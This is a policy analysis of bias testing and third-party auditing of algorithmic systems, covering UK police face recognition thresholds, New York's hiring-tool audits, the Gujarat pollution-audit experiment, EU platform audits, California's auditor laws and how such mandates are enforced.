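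With no threshold, the algorithm was almost perfect. The correct person was the top result in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%, and the results hardly differed between groups. An algorithm with scores like these on NIST's datasets would easily have met Virginia's 98% rule. But the false positive rates at different thresholds were very unequal:

| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
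|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The figures for individual groups are imprecise because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. At a threshold of 0.8, their actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even so, the difference between their rate and that of Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

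At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed 17% of Black men, compared with 9.5% of white men and 1% of Asian men. The algorithm therefore doesn't work equally well for all groups at any threshold in the table. A missed match usually benefits the person police are looking for, while a false positive can make someone else in the database a suspect.

The Home Office does not give the threshold that police used in its summary, but says the algorithm found the correct person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's results, this happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. Those are also the thresholds with large gaps in false positives. The Home Office describes these gaps as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

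*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, cites documents showing that police had known about the bias for more than a year when the Home Office published the results in December 2025. Forces had successfully lobbied to reverse a measure that reduced the bias, after complaining that they were getting fewer potential suspects. Their concern was reasonable, since a higher threshold produces fewer potential suspects and loses some real ones. But in the laboratory's results, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would have lost only 1.6% of the correct matches and removed more than 90% of the false positives.

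The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The algorithm was also out of date. Cognitec released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The test took a long time. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), the government commissioned it in winter 2023 and agreed the contracts in March 2024. The laboratory's report is dated October 2025. A yearly testing mandate with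 a publication deadline might have brought the results out sooner.

After publishing the results, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm and planned to try it out in early 2026. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the government asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. According to a separate Home Office summary, the laboratory also tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for a planned national face matching service.

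The Home Office says that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". But a test with so few volunteers in each group can easily miss a real difference. At the 0.85 setting, the old algorithm also had no statistically significant variation in false positives, although its rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white men. The new algorithm's benefit also depends on police keeping to those settings, which they resisted doing with the old one.

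### From the laboratory to real searches

The British volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often have only a frame from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. Grother showed that low resolution and turned heads can increase false matches as well as missed ones. NIST's search tests by demographic group don't cover the kind of images police often have, because they use visa-style photographs to search border photographs, and its 2019 study included no images from video surveillance. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality.

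The best recent algorithms work well on some bad photographs. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. Even a photograph in full profile returned the portrait as the top result, though most or all of the algorithms failed on a few other images. The test covered only one man's face, but it suggests that poor images are a much bigger problem for a police force with old software.

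The size of the database matters even more. The real police database is about 100 times as large as the test database. By the formula above, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the real database at the same threshold.

The real database also has a different demographic mix, which could change the gaps in false positive rates between groups. If its mix matches the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database, but more than 400 times as many of white men, so white men's false positive rate could rise much more than Black women's. The gap in real searches might be smaller than in the laboratory, or even reversed at some thresholds, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

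False positives also depend on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated each group's share of the top results in false positives at a threshold of 0.7. When it gave all six groups equal numbers of searches, Black women made up 37% of these results and white men 4%. When it matched the searches to arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. Black women were still heavily over-represented, because they account for only about 1% of the arrests.

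Live face recognition, by contrast, checks many faces against a short watchlist. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 passers-by with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and ten people on the watchlist walk past. If the system recognises nine of them, it will produce 59 alerts, of which 50 are wrong. A laboratory can measure the false positive rate, but the share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd.

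Finally, these tests leave out the officers who check the results. The Home Office's main safeguard is that a trained operator and then an investigator must review every possible match. Their review probably removes many errors, but the laboratory did not measure how many. Reviewers may find it hardest to reject the false matches that an algorithm scores most highly, because the two people in them tend to look most alike.

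Tests could get much closer to real conditions by rerunning searches from old cases in which fingerprints or DNA later identified the person. A laboratory would search a copy of the real database with the original images to see how often the algorithm found the right person. It would then delete that person's photographs from the copy and search again, so that any result above the threshold would be a false positive. Officers could review both sets of results without knowing which was which. The laboratory, not the police, should draw the cases at random, and it should keep them secret from the vendor so that it can reuse them.

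## How independent are the auditors?

New York's bias auditors may not build, sell or own the systems they audit, but they depend on the companies they audit for work, payment and data. Evidence from outside AI suggests that this dependence can make audits unreliable. In an experiment in India, researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The European Union's audits of large online platforms provide better support for letting companies hire and pay their own auditors, since most platforms have received negative verdicts. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but both let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors.

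### Selection, payment, access and liability

An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it may see and who is held responsible for its errors. An auditor with no shares in a company may still fear losing the company as a client. Even a government inspector on a fixed salary may reach the wrong result if the company withholds some of its records.

The rules under Local Law 144 mostly cover the auditor's ties to the tool and the companies behind it, apart from the audit fee. For example, they forbid a material financial interest in the employer or vendor. The fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, because otherwise no employer could hire an auditor.

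The employer or vendor chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can pick someone else the next year. The auditor sees the records its client agrees to share. The law's penalties fall on employers, so a careless auditor risks little beyond its reputation and perhaps a claim from its client. The city doesn't license auditors, and its rules don't stop them from selling other services to a client or auditing it year after year.

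In the last round of public comments, according to *Auditing Work*, one hiring platform asked the city to let companies use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Audit firms, which sell independent audits, defended the requirement. The city kept it, but interviewees said some employers had at first done their audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. Those audits would not have complied with the final rules, which exclude the employer's own staff.

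### A small market

Gerchick and colleagues found eleven auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. The big consultancies that audit companies under other technology laws had not entered the New York audit market at the time of the interviews for *Auditing Work*, between July 2023 and January 2024.

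In a market this small, one vendor can be an important client, because many employers may rely on audits of its product. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, warn of opinion shopping, a finance term for a company's search for the auditor most likely to approve its accounts. They all work for BABL AI, so they know the market first-hand but also compete in it. They see almost nothing to stop auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible. They think a firm takes a business risk if it holds itself to stricter independence rules than the city's.

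Clients may have a reason to shop for a favorable auditor even though New York's law sets no pass mark, because they still want high ratios. Nine of the people interviewed for *Auditing Work* described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients. An auditor can help a client by accepting pooled or old records without question, or by describing the results in reassuring terms. Nobody has shown that companies in New York switch auditors for such reasons. A researcher could check whether employers with low ratios in 2023 were more likely to change auditor in 2024, but only 13 of the 2023 reports have a known successor.

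### Auditors who also advise

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 17 people, whose backgrounds ranged from social statistics and software engineering to occupational psychology. They disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by improving their data collection. Others did the audit, advised companies on how to reduce the gaps it found, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Several offered more than one of these services.

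Some interviewees saw no conflict between auditing a client and advising it. Others thought that an independent auditor should give a verdict but no advice. Two of them rejected the title of auditor for this reason and instead sold audit preparation and wider consultancy, which they said paid better than audits. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with.

The case for combining auditing with consulting is stronger in New York than elsewhere, because the law there doesn't require anyone to correct a biased tool, so an auditor's advice may be the only way an audit leads to an improvement. One interviewee also said that working closely with clients on their data made for better audits. But auditors who hope to sell a client a larger consulting contract have a reason to keep that client happy, and they may later have to judge changes they recommended. In US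 financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors could follow a similar rule and still work as consultants, as long as they advise some companies and audit others.

Auditors also described pressure from clients. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. They first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Another had clients who didn't record race or sex because it was sensitive, and who concluded that their tools could not be biased. Interviewees said some auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city forbids it. A regulator that inspected auditors' working papers could have caught this, but New York has no such inspections.

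An auditor may have an incentive to tell a client that the law covers its tool, because that answer brings in a fee. Interviewees complained that the law's definition of covered tools was too open to interpretation, and several first had to persuade clients that an audit was worth the money.

Auditors do not work for job applicants. One interviewee said applicants and companies have such different needs that a firm could not be expected to satisfy both. *Auditing Work* recommends professional standards for auditors, accreditation, and an oversight body modelled on the US one that can investigate and fine financial auditors.

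### The auditors' case for criteria

Lam and colleagues want AI audits to resemble financial ones. In their "criterion audit", an auditor checks a system against a published list of requirements derived from a law, and states whether the system meets each one. They argue that auditors should have standard training and accreditation, and that the public should see at least part of the results.

In the version of the audit developed for New York, the company does the testing itself and sends its evidence to the auditor, who asks for more documents or interviews staff if necessary. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is genuine, for instance by reading official messages or watching an employee repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report and certifies that the system has passed or failed.

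BABL AI's list for New York has 14 requirements. Eight concern the impact ratios and the decisions behind them, such as which dataset the company used and what it counted as selection. If the company used selection rates, it must also test whether the differences between groups are statistically significant, which the city doesn't require. Three require that someone in the company is responsible for the risk of bias and has done that job. The last three require the company to have carried out a proper risk assessment.

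The best argument for this method is that an impact ratio means little unless someone has questioned the choices that produced it. Suppose recruiters usually contact only the candidates on the first page of a tool's ranking. A good risk assessment would show this, and the auditor could then ask whether the company had counted the right people as selected. Published requirements also make auditors easier to compare. Lam and colleagues add that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge their own work impartially.

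That last argument is weaker. An auditor who checks a company's tests depends on the company's evidence, and the company can prepare a committee charter and a risk assessment just for the audit. A pass or fail verdict also gives clients a definite result to shop for, while New York's audits only report figures. BABL AI wrote its own list of requirements, and the researchers acknowledge that companies could capture the process of setting standards, that requirements can turn into a checklist, and that the method needs regulators and accreditation bodies that don't yet exist. More demanding audits involve more judgement, so auditor independence matters even more for them than for New York's short calculation.

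### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has much stricter rules for pollution auditors than New York has for bias auditors. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams need specified degrees and must renew their certification every two years. No firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify a firm for false reports.

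*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audits were nevertheless unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had several parts:

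- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

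Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
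| Independent readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but according to independent readings, 41% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system greatly reduced false reports but didn't end them.

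Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories where they had the new incentives, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, emissions at the factories in the new system were also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

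The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the factories received all of it together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A reputation for leniency remains valuable to auditors if factories can still choose them, even with some rechecking. Auditors who get a higher fee can keep it and still take bribes if nobody rechecks their work.

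### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI audits?

The experiment is the best evidence that an auditor's incentives can change what it reports. It also suggests that licences, qualifications and limits on repeat audits are not enough to ensure accurate reports, because Gujarat had all of these when almost a third of the readings were false. But bias auditors may be more reliable than Gujarat's pollution auditors, because a New York employer can legally publish any ratio, whereas a factory needed a reading below a legal limit. Researchers have found some worthless audits in New York, such as the one with random scores, but no sign of invented figures on the scale seen in Gujarat.

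The engineers in Gujarat rechecked audits by taking a new sample from the same chimney. To recheck a bias audit, the checker would have to extract the records from the vendor's system itself. A second auditor who receives the same spreadsheet from the vendor will calculate the same ratio, even if the vendor has left out half the applicants. Rechecks needn't be frequent. If the city rechecked a random fifth of audits, a firm that did ten a year would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8^10). For the 25 known reports from 2023, the city would have had to do five rechecks.

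Random assignment also requires a list of who needs an auditor. Even the regulator in Gujarat had no definitive list, so the researchers compiled one from its records. About 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. A similar system would probably do as little about the New York employers that publish nothing, but it might work better for vendors, which are far fewer and easier to identify. The city could charge each vendor a flat fee, pay auditors from the proceeds and assign them at random from those with the right expertise. Vendors would still pay for the audits but could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

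The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report. New York does not penalize a low impact ratio. More truthful audits there would help rejected applicants and their lawyers, but might not persuade a vendor to change its software.

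### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes that the company must pay for the audit. Auditors give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each legal obligation, including those on content moderation, advertising and recommendation algorithms. The audits check legal compliance more than they test AI systems, but they show how auditors behave when wealthy clients hire and pay them.

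KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the main auditors, so the analysis partly covers its own work.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| Negative opinions on individual obligations | 11% | 6% |

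Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18 negative reports for the first round rather than 16, possibly because it includes the two without an overall opinion. On either count, the auditors were not simply giving their clients the verdict they wanted. They also lost little business over the negative verdicts. Only two of the first 19 services changed auditors for the second round, so at least 14 of the 16 with a negative verdict kept the auditor that had given it.

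A platform can receive a negative overall verdict for failing a few obligations out of dozens, so the verdict is less serious than it sounds. The failures were often on specific duties. In 2025, for example, 43% of reports had a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told people who reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how to challenge it. An auditor can check this against records, and a client can't easily dispute the result.

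Auditors were much gentler on the act's vaguest and most important duties, which are to assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 reports. Three large accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) produced 17 of them. They mostly checked that a platform had documented its process, without judging whether it had assessed the risks well. For example, three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

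Only the social network X received negative opinions on these duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating the same matters and might reach different conclusions. X hired another firm, BDO, for the next round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations the Commission was investigating.

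BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and objects that they are withholding opinions where scrutiny is most needed. An investigation can last for years, and during that time the public learns little from the audits about the disputed matters, although an auditor's opinion adds less once a regulator with its own powers is investigating.

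X's change of auditor looks like opinion shopping, but it is a single case, and some EU rules for other audits require companies to change auditors periodically. BDO also gave X a negative overall verdict because of the number of investigations, according to KPMG, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. These differences make it hard to interpret the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient or more inclined to withhold an opinion. KPMG's percentages appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

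Outside readers have also criticised how the auditors worked. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found most of the reports unambitious, with unjustified gaps and a reluctance to interpret the law. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

The EU system still has advantages over New York's. The Commission designates the platforms that need an audit, so anyone can tell which reports are missing. KPMG could name the two that had not appeared by December 2025, those of Temu and XNXX.com. Each platform must also publish its response to the auditor's recommendations, so outsiders know that X rejected them. Finally, accounting firms have regulators that can fine them for misconduct, whereas nobody can fine a New York bias auditor this way.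 Albert reports that in late 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a matter unrelated to X.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, citing concerns from "recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and SB 813 creates a status for those with proven expertise. Neither law requires audits, unlike the Illinois law on frontier developers that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

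Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors must describe their methods and standards but don't have to pass an examination, so registration isn't a licence in the usual sense. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

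The act's conflict-of-interest rules go further than New York's:

- An auditor may not have any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
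- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier drafts of the act barred auditors from taking a job with the client until 12 months after the audit, but the legislature weakened this rule, and auditors can now take one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the act's, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

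The auditor must give its report to the client, and the act doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must identify any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful because a reader of a New York audit usually can't tell what the vendor held back, but it gives the auditor no right to see more. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

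SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding.

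The rule against payment by result bans only the most blatant financial incentive. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report favourably even without a bonus, because they knew that factories could hire someone else the following year. California's laws leave that incentive in place.

| | New York | California | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Employer or vendor | The company | Researchers, at random |
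| Who pays | Employer or vendor | The company, but not by result for verification organisations | A central fund |
| What the auditor can see | The records it receives | No right of access, but must disclose important gaps | The factory, where it takes its own samples |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | The agency, after a complaint | Engineers, at random |

Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to shop for the easiest certificate. A developer whose AI was certified would have had a defence, or at least a presumption in its favour, if sued for injury or damage. The legislature removed that provision, and under the final act a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The legislature also dropped a plan for a separate state commission that, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, would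 have written both minimum and advanced safety standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed a draft of AB 1405. Its representative called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings. She warned that a register of auditors without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied in effect that businesses already rely on audited accounts and that registered AI auditors could earn the same kind of confidence.

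The Chamber had a point. The act tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few by 2029. A register could make a bad auditor look official, even with a disclaimer on the website. But without a register, clients and regulators can't see who is selling these audits or what methods they use. The remedy is to write the standards. The agency can also adopt further rules on independence and competence, which could ban auditors from selling consultancy to the same clients or limit how many years in a row they may audit one company. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, but random rechecks would be harder to introduce because the act lets the agency demand information only after someone has reported a violation.

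## How are the mandates enforced, and have legislatures kept them?

Authorities have done little to enforce the testing mandates, and several governments have dropped or postponed theirs. New York City's enforcement agency received two complaints about hiring software in two years. When it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, it found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. In 2026, Colorado repealed its requirement for yearly impact assessments before any company had to complete one, Virginia's accuracy rule for police face recognition expired, and the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

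New York's law is the only one of the four main mandates with a scale of fines. Washington's face recognition law sets no penalties, and Illinois attaches no consequence to a bad result. The federal government would have to enforce the prison mandate against itself.

### The comptroller's audit of New York City

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, examined the online complaint process, and checked the department's review of the 32 companies. They also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies the law might cover. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting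 Group, one of the main bias auditors, so some of the 32 companies were probably its clients.

The department received two complaints about automated employment decision tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason for the low number is that complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that 75% of test calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The instructions on the city's website were also unclear. But lost calls explain only part of the shortfall. If the city also lost three quarters of real complaints, the two it received would represent about eight attempts, still very few for a city of more than eight million people.

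The department's own checks were also weak. It chose the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, so all of them had already published audits. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in these audits, involving their quality, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, or how the employer posted the results. Several of the 17 could come from one employer, and the city has not established that any of them was an actual violation.

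The true number of faults may well be higher than 17. Researchers could not find the required date of first use for most published audits, and over half contained impossible impact ratios. If the 32 companies' audits were similar, an official with a short checklist would have found more problems.

The department had such a checklist, a formal "Enforcement Workbook". According to DLA Piper, it did not use the workbook or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it decided whether companies had broken the law. It had consulted that office when it wrote the rules.

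Six months earlier, the commissioner at the time had given the City Council part of the explanation. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, so it took an "education-first" approach, with public guidance and meetings for auditors, businesses and civil rights groups. Lack of expertise could explain why officials missed a badly chosen dataset, but it is a poor excuse for overlooking missing dates or impossible ratios.

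The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department fully accepted ten. It agreed to write clearer instructions, train its staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. But it declined, at least in part, to research why complaints were rare, to look for violations nobody had complained about, and to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might review some of those.

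Inspecting published audits more strictly could make the law's incentives worse if the city doesn't also look for missing ones. An employer that publishes an imperfect audit would take a bigger risk than before, while the risk of publishing nothing would stay the same. The yearly renewal checks help a little because an employer that has published one audit can't quietly stop, but they also give cautious lawyers another reason to advise against publishing the first.

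### Why applicants rarely complain

Applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that software scored them. Employers must tell them, but an employer that skips the audit will probably skip the notice too, and the applicant will then see only an ordinary rejection.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also lets candidates ask in writing what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, if the employer hasn't posted this on its website. The employer has 30 days to answer. Few candidates are likely to ask about a tool they have never heard of.

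The most obvious violation an applicant could spot is a notice about a tool without a published audit. In the Cornell search, only two of the 391 employers had published a notice but no audit. Applicants may have had reason to complain about a few more that sent notices by email, but the system still mainly catches employers that give notice and don't publish an audit.

Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, because a complaint won't get them the job and any fine goes to the city. They can't tell whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply, so even a well-informed complaint may be about a practice the law allows.

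Officials could find more violations if they investigated without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt note that the law permits this, though the department has rarely done it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's guide to the department, says the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department could subpoena vendors' customer lists and compare them with the published audits. Lists from a few large vendors could probably identify hundreds of employers.

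### Fines and lawsuits

On paper, an employer that stays silent risks a large fine. At the city's standard penalty amounts, using a tool for a year without an audit would cost $546,225, and failing to notify 1,000 candidates could add about $1.5 million.

Publishing a bad result is also risky, because rejected applicants can use it in court. If publishing a low impact ratio adds five percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit that would cost the employer $500,000, the expected cost is $25,000. An employer that cared only about money should then publish if it thinks the chance of being fined for the full year is above 4.6% ($25,000/$546,225). But if it expects to be fined for only one day, or $375, it would save money by not publishing even if it were certain to be caught. The official fine therefore matters less than whether the city looks for employers that don't publish and fines them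 for every day.

A low ratio also carries less legal risk than the biggest discrimination awards suggest. The main federal law on employment discrimination allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and caps them at $300,000 per person at the largest employers. A low ratio is evidence only of adverse impact, for which federal courts can order back pay and changes to how the employer hires. Back pay can still be large if thousands of applicants sue together, and state and city laws may allow larger awards.

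Federal enforcement is also weakening. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Burrows considers this rule one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI. Weaker enforcement might make employers less afraid to publish a low ratio. It would also make the ratio less useful to the people it is meant to protect, although they could still sue on their own.

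### The city under a new commissioner

The department's leadership and budget have changed since the comptroller's audit. Before taking office as mayor, Zohran Mamdani said many city laws went unenforced partly for lack of money and that he would double the department's funding, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025). He appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that the department had more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations.

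Levine has said that his AI strategy includes enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an article in The Chief, a New York labour newspaper. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. However, the department's most visible work on algorithms has been on pricing, including its support for a ban on using personal data to set prices.

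No investigation or fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public in 2026. The department may still have acted, since investigations often stay private until they end. Timko and Schmidt mention rare enforcement actions in the earlier period, but say the department did not check whether employers had fixed the problems. The rules also appear unchanged. In July 2026 the city's page for them, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), still listed the version that took effect in July 2023.

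It is too early to judge the new leadership by this. The department refused in 2025 to search for violations, and Levine can reverse that decision without a new law. A case against an employer that had published nothing would be a good early sign, because officials would have had to find the violation without relying on the employer's own publications.

### Which mandates lawmakers have kept

The older mandates have mostly survived, but several newer or stricter duties have not taken effect or have lapsed:

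| Law | Duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit | In force, with unchanged rules |
| Illinois, AI video interviews | Yearly figures on applicants' race and ethnicity | In force |
| Washington State, face recognition | Periodic testing by agencies, and access for outside testers | In force |
| Federal prisons, First Step Act | Yearly validation of the risk tool | In force |
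| Virginia, police face recognition | 98% accuracy and yearly NIST results | Expired in July 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Yearly impact assessments | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Colorado, insurance | Tests for unfair discrimination | Law in force, but testing rules not adopted |
| European Union, AI Act | Assessment and monitoring of high-risk systems | Postponed |

Colorado had no test results to judge, and Virginia's rule produced very few, so the table doesn't show that lawmakers dropped these duties because testing had failed. The surviving mandates are among the least demanding for business. New York's sets no pass mark, the Illinois duty may cover nobody, and the other two apply to government agencies.

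### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that affect important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Companies that used them would have had to run a risk management programme, complete a yearly impact assessment, tell people about the system and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

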